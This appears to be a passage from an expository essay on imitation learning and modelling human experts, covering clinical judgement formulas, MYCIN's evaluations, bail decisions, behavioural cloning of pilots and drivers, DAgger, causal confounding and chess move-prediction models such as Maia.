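| Average psychologist | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| All 29 psychologists' ratings averaged | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

In the invented example, the judge would need a C above 0.37 to beat her model. Goldberg's average psychologist would have needed only about 0.13. The real psychologists had some unmodelled knowledge, but too little to make up for their inconsistency.

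The last row shows another way to remove inconsistency. Averaging 29 psychologists' ratings cancels much of the random error while keeping the knowledge they share, so the average beat both the typical formula and a formula fitted to the average. But all 29 have to rate every patient, while a fitted formula needs no more of their time.

The model is therefore more accurate because it copies the judge imperfectly. In the invented example, a perfect copy that included the effects of the judge's bad nights would score 0.44. Some programs that copy game players also outperform those players, but the comparison in Goldberg's study is simple enough to show where the improvement comes from.

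"Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for Rₛ, because Rₛ will also be low if a judge steadily follows a rule that a weighted sum can't express. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed Meehl's data and found that models that accounted for how widely a patient's scores were scattered fitted the psychologists' ratings better than the plain weighted sum. So part of what the simple formula treats as error was systematic. Asking judges to rate the same cases twice, as Hoffman did, shows how much of the remainder is systematic. Finding out whether the systematic part is useful requires the true outcomes.

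### Mistakes that every judge makes

Removing random error does not remove systematic error. If a psychologist always gives too much weight to one scale, a formula fitted to her judgments will do the same, and if all her colleagues share the habit, averaging their ratings won't help. In *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, Ganzach (2000) found a shared habit of this kind in Meehl's data. Compared with the weights that best predicted the diagnoses, the psychologists gave too much weight to signs of illness and too little to other information.

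Such errors limit how well a model copied from a judge can perform. With the same 11 scales, weights fitted directly to the patients' diagnoses gave a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.31 for the average psychologist's formula. Simply adding three scales and subtracting two gave 0.44. Goldberg therefore recommended modelling the judge only where nobody has reliable records of the outcomes. His example is a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who seldom finds out what happened to callers.

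Without outcomes, it is also hard to know which clinicians to copy. Goldberg found that the psychologists whose ratings were easiest to predict were no more accurate than the others. The formulas for those who agreed most with the group were about as accurate as the group's average, while the formulas for those who agreed less were either much better or much worse.

### When the experts disagree

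In medicine, the usual substitute for a known outcome is the opinion of other experts. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes three evaluations from the 1970s in which the team behind MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended treatments for serious infections, used this standard. MYCIN's programmers wrote its rules with the help of specialists rather than training it on recorded decisions, but anyone who scores a learned copy against experts faces the same problem.

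In the first evaluation, five Stanford specialists reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients and approved of just under 75% of it. In the second, ten specialists, half of them from other centres, again approved of about 75%. This seemed low for an expert program, but nobody knew how often the specialists would have approved of one another's advice. The specialists also knew they were assessing a computer, and seemed to judge it more strictly than they would a colleague.

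For the third evaluation, on meningitis, the team mixed MYCIN's recommendations with those of Stanford physicians and didn't tell the evaluators which were which. MYCIN's advice was comparable to that of the infectious disease experts, and an approval rating of 75% turned out to be higher than Stanford faculty members generally achieved. A program can't agree with every expert when the experts disagree with one another, so its score means little without the experts' scores on the same test.

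### What the clinician saw and the record left out

MYCIN's first evaluators also complained that they couldn't get a "feel" for the patients from a printout of the program's questions and the answers, and they wondered how the program could. For the second evaluation, the team gave them copies of the patients' charts.

A model of a clinician will miss anything that affects her judgement but isn't in the record. Suppose an emergency physician admits patients who look grey, and nobody records how patients look. If greyness is unrelated to the recorded cues, its effect becomes unexplained variation in her decisions, and the model loses whatever she gained from noticing it. If older patients look grey more often, the model will give extra weight to age. It may then recommend admitting healthy-looking old people and sending home grey-looking young ones, even though it matches most of her past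 decisions. A program that copies a driver can go wrong in a similar way if the driver reacts to something the camera doesn't show.

Goldberg's study avoided this problem because the psychologists had only the 11 scores that the formulas used. That made the comparison fair, but it also took away an advantage clinicians usually have, since a psychologist who interviews a patient may pick up a great deal that isn't in the test scores. This extra information would raise C in the lens model equation, and the psychologist might then beat the formula.

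Real decisions also develop over time. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of how clinicians use information from AI systems, observed care teams at work and had clinicians think aloud. It found that their decisions were complex, non-linear and affected by new information and changing priorities. A formula fitted to one list of numbers per patient can't represent how a physician orders a test, waits for the result and changes her mind.

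### Outcomes that the decision hides

Even where an institution records outcomes, its decisions may determine which ones it can record. A court can find out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. If a physician admits a patient, the hospital can't find out how that patient would have fared at home.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. The judge releases the 500 who have family in the courtroom and jails the rest, but nobody records whose family was there. Of those released, 10% fail to return. Of those jailed, 40% would have failed to return if released. A program trained on the outcomes of the released defendants will predict a 10% risk for anyone with this record. If the court relied on that prediction and released all 1,000, it would expect 100 people to fail to return, but 250 would. More data from the same judge would not correct the estimate,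 which would only settle closer to 10%.

Researchers can still measure fidelity, because the court records every decision, including decisions to jail. But the missing outcomes make it hard to measure task success, and therefore to show that a model is better than the judge. The model can look accurate on all the defendants whose outcomes are known and still be badly wrong about the others.

Differences between judges can provide part of the missing evidence. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and a strict judge releases 60% of defendants while a lenient one releases 80%. From every 80 defendants the lenient judge released, researchers can have the program pick 20 it would have jailed. The outcomes of the remaining 60 are known, and researchers can compare them with the outcomes of the 60 in every 100 whom the strict judge released. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this kind of comparison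 in 2018 to study bail decisions in New York City. It can test whether a program would choose the additional defendants to jail better than the strict judge did, but not what would happen if the program released people whom the lenient judge had jailed.

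## Pilots and drivers copied from their recorded actions

When a pilot pulls back the stick, she changes the speed and altitude she faces a second later. A program that copies her can match nearly all her recorded actions and still crash, because once it has the controls, its own actions determine which situations it meets. Goldberg's study did not have this problem, because a psychologist's rating of one patient had no effect on the next patient's test scores.

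### Learning to Fly

Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie tried to copy pilots in "Learning to Fly" (1992). Bain and Sammut describe the experiment in detail in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (2001). Three people each flew the same route 30 times in a flight simulator. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out, turned right, turned left towards the runway, lined up, descended and landed. Whenever a pilot changed a control, the simulator logged the new setting along with readings such as speed, altitude and heading. The full record contained about 90,000 of these events.

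People take at least a second to respond to something sudden, and pilots often act on where they expect the aircraft to be. The log didn't show what prompted each action, and the researchers had no way to find out, so they paired each one with the aircraft's state a fixed time earlier.

They then used a program called C4.5 to build *decision trees*, which are sequences of simple tests that end in an action. Each of the seven stages had four trees, one each for the elevator, the thrust, the flaps and the "rollers" that bank the aircraft. This is one pilot's elevator tree for take-off:

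- If the nose's elevation is above 4, keep the pitch level.
- Otherwise, if the airspeed is zero, keep the pitch level.
- Otherwise, pull back hard.

Because of the built-in delay, the nose kept rising to about 11, close to the pilot's usual figure. In turns, one tree banked the aircraft and another pulled the nose up whenever the aircraft was banked. The two trees were not directly connected, but together they produced a coordinated turn.

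Each pilot got a separate autopilot because people can fly the same route in different ways. To hold a steady altitude, one pilot might adjust the throttle while another might keep adjusting the elevator. A program trained on both pilots might mix their methods into a technique that no pilot uses.

To test the trees learned from the pilots' actions, the researchers let them fly the simulator, with hand-written code to decide when each stage ended. They removed more and more branches until the autopilot could no longer control the aircraft properly, and kept the smallest trees that still worked.

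The finished autopilots flew very smoothly, which Bain and Sammut call the "clean-up effect". The pilots' logs were full of slips and corrections, and removing branches seems to have discarded most of them. Goldberg's formulas outperformed the psychologists for a similar reason. But removing branches could also discard a rare action that is the right response to a rare situation.

But the autopilots could fail entirely in situations outside the range of the record, and they coped poorly with disturbances or a different starting position. Bain and Sammut partly attribute this to the lack of any representation of goals. The take-off tree pulls the stick back under certain conditions, but it doesn't represent the goal of reaching 2,000 feet, so the autopilot can't switch to another way of getting there. Training with added noise helped somewhat.

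A later method, CHURPS, relied less on recorded behaviour. Its designer, Stirling, asked an expert to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly each control affected each quantity that mattered. A program used these estimates to work out what to do for every combination of small and large deviations, including cases where some controls had failed, and then compressed the results into decision trees. CHURPS controlled the same simulated aircraft and a simulated steel mill. It could tolerate failed controls, which a log of normal flights would not cover, but it needed an expert who could give reasonable estimates.

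### What cloning minimises

Michie, in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, describes behavioural cloning as the reconstruction of skills from human performance data. Most current versions train a policy to give high probability to the recorded actions. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, write the quantity to minimise as

−Σᵢ Σₕ log π(aₕ⁽ⁱ⁾ | sₕ⁽ⁱ⁾).

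Here i numbers the recorded flights or drives, h numbers the steps in each, s is the situation, a is the action the expert took, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives that action. If the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, that step adds 0.11 to the total. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one of 0.01 adds 4.6. The best policy makes the whole record most probable.

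This sum includes only situations that the expert reached. If a driver always stays within 20 centimetres of the centre of her lane, two copies that steer identically within that range would get the same score, even if one turns sharply into the ditch when it is 40 centimetres off-centre and the other steers gently back. Holding back some of her drives for testing wouldn't reveal the difference, because she stays near the centre in those too.

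### How small errors build up

Suppose a copy has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step of a 100-step drive. If it recovers at once, it loses an average of 100 × 0.01 = 1 step. If it never recovers, every step from the first mistake onwards is lost. The chance that it is still on course after step t is 0.99ᵗ, so the average number of lost steps is

(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37.

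About 63% of drives go wrong at some point, even though the copy would match 99% of the expert's recorded actions. The table shows how the loss depends on the length of the drive and the error rate.

| Steps in the drive | Chance of a mistake per step | Steps lost if the copy recovers at once | Steps lost if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 37 |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 114 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
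| 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 18.8 |

If a copy rarely makes mistakes but never recovers from them, doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples its loss. Researchers call this *compounding error*, and for years they thought it made cloning unsuitable for long tasks.

That conclusion was too pessimistic. According to Sriraman and colleagues, Foster and others have shown that a cloned policy's shortfall need not grow with the length of the task. We can see why by applying the bound for the timber grader's checklists to whole drives instead of boards. Suppose the expert follows one of 59,049 candidate rules without error. After 140 recorded drives, we can be 95% sure that every rule that matches all of them will leave her course on at most 10% of future drives.

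The length of a drive doesn't appear in this calculation, because a longer drive also contains more examples. The guarantee amounts to a mistake rate of about 0.1% per step for 100-step drives and about 0.01% for 1,000-step drives. Errors still compound for a copy with a given error rate, but recording longer drives can lower that rate.

The guarantee holds only if the expert's own rule is among the candidates and the most that can go wrong on a whole drive does not grow with the drive's length. The first condition often fails for robots, because a human demonstrator may see or feel things that the robot's sensors can't detect. Sriraman and colleagues mention this as one explanation for why methods that keep consulting the expert often work better in practice than cloning from a fixed record.

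### Asking about the copy's own situations

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the standard method of this kind. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in 2011. In outline, it works like this:

1. Train a copy on the expert's recorded actions.
2. Let the copy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what she would do in each of those situations.
4. Add her answers to the record, train a new copy, and repeat.

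If the first copy drifts 40 centimetres from the centre of the lane, the driver says how she would steer from there, and the next copy can learn to return. This could move the copy from the table's last column towards the one before it. It also saves her time, because she answers questions only about situations the copy actually gets into, not about every possible position on the road. L* benefits similarly from choosing which sequences to query.

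A fixed record, however long, can't supply these answers if the expert never visits the situations in question. DAgger needs an expert who is still available and a safe way to let an imperfect copy act, such as a simulator or a supervisor who can take over. The expert also has to say what to do without being in control, which may be hard for a pilot who flies largely by feel. She can pull the stick back at the right moment but may not be able to look at a frozen display and say how far she would have pulled it.

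In *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that use learned models, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that real attempts take time, equipment and often human supervision. A failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot where it can't continue its original plan. The robots in the survey learn from demonstrations across many different machines, from simulated interaction and from feedback on their own attempts. Many use *vision–language–action* policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

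Unfamiliar situations remain a problem even with this broader training. Gao and colleagues warn that a skill may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes. A robot may recognise a new cup but be unable to grip it, and one arm may be unable to make a movement that suits another. If the gripper misses the cup, the cause could be an outdated estimate of the cup's position, a poor choice of grip or a late movement. If the demonstrator never misses, the recordings contain no examples of how to recover from these errors.

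### Brake lights and tail lights

A copy can also learn the wrong rule in situations that the record does cover. In a well-known 2019 example from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, a camera films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, but braking causes the light to come on, and the driver is responding to the road.

Suppose the record has 1,000 frames, with five periods of braking that last 20 frames each, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. A copy that brakes whenever the light is on will be wrong only at the first frame of each period and the first frame after it. That makes 10 mistakes, or 99% agreement with the driver. When the copy drives, the light is off at the start, so the copy doesn't brake. The light therefore stays off, and the copy never brakes.

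An average error rate can hide this fault, because the ten mistakes include every moment when the driver decided to brake. Covering the light would make the copy look worse at first, since it would lose its best predictor, but the copy would then have to learn from the road. DAgger can also expose the fault. When the copy drives towards a pedestrian with the light off, the driver will label each frame "brake", and the false rule will no longer fit the record.

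The opposite problem arises when the record leaves out information the driver used. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, consider a program that learns to follow another car from drone footage. The driver can see the tail light of the car in front, but the drone can't. In their simplified example, the car in front slows half the time. The driver accelerates only when it isn't slowing, so she always does the right thing.

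The copy can learn only that she accelerates half the time. If it accelerates at random half the time, it will be right half the time and earn half her reward. More footage won't help, and neither will DAgger as long as the copy can't detect the light. The driver would give the right action each time, but the copy couldn't distinguish between two situations that need different actions. The same problem arose with the emergency physician's grey-looking patients.

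Missing information isn't always harmful. In another version of the example, the driver accelerates 90% of the time, and the other 10% are random slips unrelated to the car in front. A copy that accelerates at random 90% of the time earns the same average reward as the driver. The tail light causes trouble because it reveals something that affects both what the driver does and what happens next. Statisticians call such a factor a *confounder*.

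Bareinboim and colleagues prove that cloning matches the expert's average reward if there are no unrecorded confounders and the copy receives every recorded variable that directly influences the expert's actions. For instance, if the footage showed how sharply the car in front was slowing, the copy could use that, and the tail light would no longer matter.

They also give a broader condition, the *imitation backdoor* condition, under which cloning can work even with some unrecorded confounders. Each of the copy's actions must meet at least one of two requirements:

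- The action no longer affects the outcome, once the copy has taken its later actions.
- The copy's inputs account for every reason that the action and the outcome vary together, apart from the effect of the action itself.

The first condition covers mistakes that a later action makes irrelevant. A copy might choose the wrong speed early on because it lacks some information, but this does no harm if it sets the speed again before the speed can affect the gap between the cars. The second condition is that, given the copy's inputs, the expert's choice of action gives no further information about unrecorded causes of the outcome.

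Checking the condition requires a diagram of what influences what, which usually can't be drawn from the recorded actions alone. When the copy can use everything recorded before each action, the condition is also necessary, meaning that if it fails, cloning does worse than the expert in at least one system that fits the diagram.

Giving the copy more inputs can therefore make it worse. Bareinboim and colleagues tested this on 10,000 randomly generated systems for each of several diagrams. For one diagram, the average gap from the expert's performance was 0.13% for a copy that used every available variable and 0.04% for a copy whose inputs met the condition. For another, the gap was 0.20% for a copy that used only the recorded variables that directly influenced the expert's choices, and 0.05% for a copy whose inputs met the condition. These gaps are small because they are averages over random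 systems, whereas in the tail light example the copy loses half the reward.

### Experts whose hands slip

So far, the expert has always done what she meant to do. Sriraman and colleagues study a *noisy* expert, who takes her intended action most of the time but sometimes slips. They aim to copy her intended actions without the slips.

The record may not be enough to work out what a driver meant to do, even for a single decision. Suppose every slip is a case of coasting when the driver meant to do something else. The table shows two drivers who face the same situation many times.

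| Driver | Intended actions | Chance of a slip | Recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Always brakes | 20% | 80% brake, 20% coast |
| Second | Brakes 8 times in 9, otherwise coasts | 10% | 80% brake, 20% coast |

The second driver brakes in 0.9 × 8/9 = 80% of cases, so the two records are the same. But a faithful copy of the first driver should always brake, while a faithful copy of the second should sometimes coast. Even an endless record wouldn't show which driver produced it, and further questions wouldn't help if the answers contained the same slips.

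Recorded actions alone can't show whether an unusual action was a slip or intended, so a learner needs further assumptions. Sriraman and colleagues assume that the expert always intends the same action in the same situation, which rules out a driver who varies her actions on purpose. They also assume limits on how often the expert slips and how often any one wrong action results. If she slips at most 40% of the time and no single action makes up more than a quarter of the slips, the right action will appear at least 60% of the time and each wrong one at most 10%. A learner can then take her most frequent action in each situation as the one she intends. The researchers who removed branches from the pilots' decision trees made a similar assumption, that unusual actions were mostly slips.

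Long tasks can also require far more recorded data, even if the learner has an exact description of the slips. In the worst case, the amount needed grows roughly in proportion to (1 − η)^(−H), where η is the chance of a slip at each step and H is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, a 1% slip rate multiplies the data needed by about 3, a 5% rate by about 170, and a 10% rate by about 38,000.

An expert's slips can keep her from reaching the situations where candidate rules differ. In a 100-step flight that ends at any slip, for example, two rules might differ only at the last step. If the expert slips 10% of the time, she reaches that step on only about one flight in 34,000, so even a large record might not contain a single useful example. If the copy flies instead and the expert says what she would do at each step, any slips in her answers don't end the flight. The copy can then reach the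 last step every time, because the two rules agree on the first 99.

Sriraman and colleagues prove that this kind of questioning reduces the growth from exponential to polynomial in the number of steps when the learner has a full description of the slips. If the learner lacks that description but the assumptions about intentions and slips hold, the number of flights needed doesn't depend on their length.

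Slips in real flights are often less damaging than this. The pilots in "Learning to Fly" made many slips and usually corrected them, and each correction gave the program an example of how to recover. The record of a pilot who never drifted off course would be cleaner but less useful for learning to recover.

The researchers tested their method, NAIL, on language models, whose actions are successive pieces of text. In one test, a small network had to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 7, writing out its intermediate steps. With a nearly perfect expert, most methods succeeded, and cloning from a fixed record learned fastest. The researchers then gave the expert a 20% chance of an error at each piece of text and made everything after its first error random. Cloning learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert, and the usual methods that question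 the expert also learned nothing. Both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy.

NAIL differs from those usual methods mainly in that the copy always takes the action to which it assigns the highest probability at each step. The usual methods pick actions at random according to their probabilities, so an unlucky pick can lead the copy off course during training.

The second test used school mathematics problems. A teacher model with about a billion parameters normally solved 59.89% of them, but solved none when the researchers made its choices much more random. A smaller student model trained by cloning that random teacher also solved none, as did students trained with the usual questioning methods. But one version of NAIL taught the student to solve some of the problems, so a teacher that never solves a problem can evidently still give useful guidance about individual steps.

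In the mathematics test with the normal teacher, all the questioning methods did substantially better than cloning, whereas cloning did best in the addition test with a clean expert. The student in the mathematics test was much smaller than its teacher and probably couldn't reproduce all of its behaviour. The results therefore fit the view that consulting the expert helps most when the expert's rule is not among the rules the student can learn.

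### Recordings without actions

Most video of people driving, playing games and using tools has no log of their control settings. A learner trained on such video has only a sequence of situations and has to work out the actions as well.

With one demonstrator, it can be impossible to separate the demonstrator's actions from the system's own behaviour. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a video of a television that keeps changing channel. If the channel changes in half of all minutes, someone off-camera might be pressing a remote control half the time on a set that responds perfectly, or a faulty set might be changing by itself with nobody in the room, and both explanations fit any amount of video.

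Schur proves that recordings of several demonstrators can resolve this, if we know who appears in each one. The demonstrators must differ in how they act, while the system responds to a given action in the same way for everyone. For each situation,

p(next | now, person) = Σₐ p(next | now, a) × π(a | now, person).

The videos show the left side, which is how often each next situation follows for that person. The right side adds up the effects of the possible actions a, weighted by how often that person takes each one.

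A slightly faulty television might change channel in 10% of minutes when nobody presses the button and in 90% of minutes when someone does. If one viewer never presses it, another presses it in half of all minutes, and a third presses it every minute, their videos will show changes in 10%, 50% and 90% of minutes. The television is the same in all three cases, so the viewers must be causing the difference.

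These figures would also fit a perfect television that changes only when someone presses the button, with viewers who press it in 10%, 50% and 90% of minutes. Schur's method chooses the explanation in which the effects of the actions differ as little as the data allow, here 10% and 90%. This explanation is correct if the viewers are varied enough. With only two possible actions, one viewer must never press the button and another must always press it. With three or more actions, the requirement is less strict, and no viewer has to stick to a single action.

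The approach resembles identifying a plant under feedback by running it with two controllers. It also uses the differences between people that led the 1992 researchers to train a separate autopilot for each pilot.

The result depends on who the demonstrators are and what they are using. If each viewer had a different television, a difference in the videos could come from the televisions, and the method might wrongly attribute it to the viewers. The method also requires the number of possible actions, and it can't distinguish two actions that always have the same effect. Even when it works, it finds two actions and their effects, but not which action is pressing the button. A few recordings with labelled actions are enough to identify it.

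Some practical systems start with labelled recordings. Schur describes VPT, a 2022 system that learned from a small amount of labelled gameplay to infer which action had been taken between one moment and the next. It then used those inferences to label a large collection of internet videos and trained a policy on them. Any mistakes in the inferred actions become part of the record that the policy copies. Robots need a further step because a human hand and a gripper move differently. Gao and colleagues note that what a model learns from videos of people still has to be connected to the robot's own movements, using either data from the robot or a suitable method of translating the actions.

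## Checkers and chess players copied from their moves

The record of a board game is more complete than a recording of a pilot or driver. It gives the whole position before each move, and the moves are the player's only actions. A game also has a result, so researchers can measure how well a program plays separately from how closely it matches a player.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved with experience. It scored positions by features such as which side controlled its back row. Samuel asked some of the best players in the world which features to use, but he reports in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that the players were "quite unable" to put their immense knowledge into words. So he had the program learn from about 250,000 positions in masters' games. Most of the games were draws, and when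 a game had a winner, the program used only the winner's moves.

The program stored what it learned in *signature tables*. Each table covers a small group of features and has a cell for every combination of their values. A table can therefore represent a feature that helps only alongside another, which a weighted sum can't do. Further tables combine the results into a single score.

Suppose a master had nine legal moves. The program looks up the cell for the board that each move would produce. For the master's move, it adds 8, the number of rejected moves, to that cell's tally A. For each rejected move, it adds 1 to the cell's tally D. The cell's value is

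C = (A − D)/(A + D).

If a cell has matched the master's move twice, once with eight alternatives and once with seven, its A is 15. If it has also matched five rejected moves, its D is 5, and its value is (15 − 5)/(15 + 5) = 0.5.

Adding 8 instead of 1 makes up for the larger number of rejected moves. If a combination of features had nothing to do with the master's choice, it would belong to the chosen move one time in nine. On average it would then gain 8 × 1/9 in A and 1 × 8/9 in D. These amounts are equal, so its value would stay near zero.

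This method assigns credit by correlation. The master's move gives a single piece of feedback on the whole evaluation, and the tallies spread it over every feature present, with no information about which one the master was responding to. A feature that merely tends to accompany good moves therefore gets credit too. Samuel was later dismissive of the method in a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), where he called the program's improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of the method's merit.

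After learning from almost 174,000 moves, the program rated the master's move above every alternative in 38% of 895 test positions. In another 26%, exactly one other move scored as high or higher. Positions often have two equally good moves, so Samuel estimated that the program would choose an acceptable move about 64% of the time without looking ahead. The tables rated about 74% of the rejected moves below the master's, compared with 63% for a weighted sum of the features.

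The program could also learn without masters, by adjusting its weights so that its quick scores came closer to those from its own deeper search. In the original 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel reported that the program could learn in 8 to 10 hours of play to play better than the person who wrote it. Learning from masters' games was faster, at 300 to 600 moves a minute instead of about one.

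In actual games, the program combined its learned evaluation with search. A version that used a weighted sum lost all four games it played by mail against the world champion, W. F. Hellman, in 1965, though it drew a hurried game against him in person. Samuel hoped the tables would do much better, but according to the epilogue, even non-masters learned to lead the program into positions that it played very badly. Distribution shift is a likely cause. Samuel had already noticed that the search reached combinations of features that rarely or never occurred in the masters' games, so the table cells for those combinations had little or no data.

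### Predicting human chess moves

Chess programs can learn from far more games. By 2020, people had played over a billion on the free website Lichess, which gives each player a *rating* that rises after wins and falls after losses. The average rating was then 1525. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used these games to build Maia, nine neural networks that predict a person's next move. There is one network for each 100-point rating band from the 1100s to the 1900s, trained on 12 million games between players in that band.

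The main measure was *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which a program's top choice is the move the person played. Maia's best score was 52.9%, and each Maia network did best on players rated close to those it had learned from. Stockfish, the leading chess engine, matched 33 to 41% of moves. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%.

Websites often make a chess engine easier to beat by limiting how far ahead it searches. Limiting Stockfish this way didn't make it a better model of weak players. Its strongest versions predicted even weak players' moves most accurately.

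Weak players' errors follow patterns that weakening an engine doesn't reproduce. In an invented position with 21 legal moves, suppose 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% all make the same tempting mistake. An engine that always plays the best move matches 40% of the players. An engine weakened to find the best move only 40% of the time, and otherwise to pick at random from the other 20, succeeds as often as the players do but matches only 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6/20, or about 18%, of their moves. A copy that always predicts the mistake matches 60%.

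Search helps an engine win, but adding it to Maia reduced its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. The training data matter even more. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on human games to produce Maia-3, the most accurate predictor of human moves at the time. The same network design, trained on games that Leela had played against itself, made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, and versions of Leela that used it beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

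The table shows accuracy on 884,049 positions from Lichess games. Allie is a network that learned from sequences of moves, much as a language model learns from words.

| Model | Year | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 2020 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 2025 | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 57.1% |

Nobody knows the highest move-matching accuracy a model could reach. If players split 60–40 between two moves, even a perfect model can match only 60% of their moves. The limit probably varies with skill. *Matilda* (2026) reports that Maia-3 matched 52.1% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200 and 61.2% by those rated 2500 to 2800.

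### What the clock adds

The designers of Maia-3 discarded moves made after a player's clock had fallen below 30 seconds, and gave the network no information about time. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, kept those moves and trained two networks of the same design, giving only one the clocks and the pace of recent moves. The network with this information was 0.73 percentage points more accurate overall, and 2.45 points more accurate when players had less than 5% of their starting time left.

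People's moves became much worse as time ran out. The network without a clock had learned an average of how people play with plenty of time and with almost none, so it played worse than the former and better than the latter. In positions where players were short of time, they blundered on 11.6% of moves, the network with the clock on 11.4% and the network without it on 9.5%. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the network with the clock the same positions but false readings that showed plenty of time, its rate dropped to 9.0%. The clock therefore affected its moves directly, rather than just indicating the kinds of position that arise late in a game.

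A larger version of their network matched 57.9% of moves under Maia-3's own test rules, compared with 57.5% for Maia-3. With less than 5% of the time left, it led by nearly five percentage points.

### Mistakes and single players

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained networks to predict whether a player was about to blunder, that is, make a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. In a test set where half the moves were blunders, the best network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when also given the players' ratings, their remaining time and an engine's assessment of the position. Predicting *which* mistake someone will make is harder. *Maia-2* (2024) found that every model it tested became less accurate as the human moves got worse, and suggests that bad moves are more random.

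Models can also copy individuals. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) personalised Maia to single players and predicted their moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best standard Maia for each player. Given a sample of one player's games, the models could identify the player from 400 candidates almost perfectly. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022) developed a direct method for identifying players. It focused on moves after the opening, because many players repeat openings from memory.

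A player may have played too few games to train a model on. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) therefore matches a new player to similar "prototype" players, then adjusts the model to the new player's own moves. Grandmasters have been especially hard to model. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), personalising Maia-2's setting for players rated above 2000 improved average accuracy by only 0.5%.

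### Copies that play better than their sources

Edwin Zhang and others asked in 2024 whether a program trained only on people's games could outplay all of those people, which they called *transcendence*. Suppose many players each choose the best move 60% of the time and each of four bad moves 10% of the time. A network trained on their games learns these probabilities. It will find the best move 60% of the time if it picks moves at random in the same proportions, but every time if it always picks the most probable move.

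Programmers adjust this with a setting called *temperature*. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, 0.6 becomes 0.36 and each 0.1 becomes 0.01, so the best move's share rises to 0.36/0.40, or 90%.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on Lichess games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300, and both networks reached ratings of about 1500 at low temperatures. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers linked to less variety in its training data. They also proved that a network can't surpass the best expert it learns from without lowering the temperature or something like it. A program that samples from the experts' combined probabilities gets the average of their scores in any set of positions, and an average can't exceed the best score.

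The players' errors can be systematic. If three players have different blind spots, two will be right wherever the third is wrong, so the most common move will be correct. Goldberg's formulas beat the psychologists they copied in a similar way, by removing inconsistency.

As with the psychologists, averaging can't remove an error that most players share. In the position with the tempting mistake, 60% of players make it, so a program that always picks the most probable move will make it every time. The average player does better, avoiding the mistake 40% of the time.

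A copy may also be capable of stronger play than it shows. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a single network with a setting for the player's rating. The researchers chose positions in which Maia-2 blundered at the lowest setting but found the best move at the highest. Simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from its internal activity with an average accuracy of about 96%, which barely changed with the setting. The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer to choose the best move. At settings below 1200, its accuracy on new positions of this kind rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

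So the network had kept information that it didn't use in its weak moves. The same network also has to imitate strong players, which helps explain why. This result doesn't show that a beginner who makes the same blunder has noticed the threat.

### Good moves without the master's taste

Samuel's method treated the master's move as the only correct one. If a position has five winning moves, a program built to play well can choose any of them, but one built to copy a particular master has to learn which move that master prefers.

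Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, prove that a learner can sometimes be correct nearly as often as a demonstrator even when it can't predict which correct answer she will give. The learner receives one correct answer to each training question and a limited set of candidate marking schemes, one of which is right. It has no information about how she chooses among correct answers, and her preferences could be different for every question, so no learner could match them. But the number of examples it needs to be correct nearly as often as she is grows only with the logarithm of the number of schemes.

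A vote among the schemes shows how this can work. In this example, the demonstrator always plays a correct move, and the program starts with 1,024 schemes that have one vote each. In each position, the program chooses the move with the most votes, then sees the demonstrator's move. It discards every scheme that marks her move wrong, and doubles the votes of those that mark her move right and the program's move wrong.

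The program's move had at least as many votes as hers, so the program discards at least as many votes as it adds, and the total never rises above 1,024. The right scheme's votes double with each mistake the program makes. After ten mistakes that scheme would have all 1,024 votes, so the program can make at most ten mistakes.

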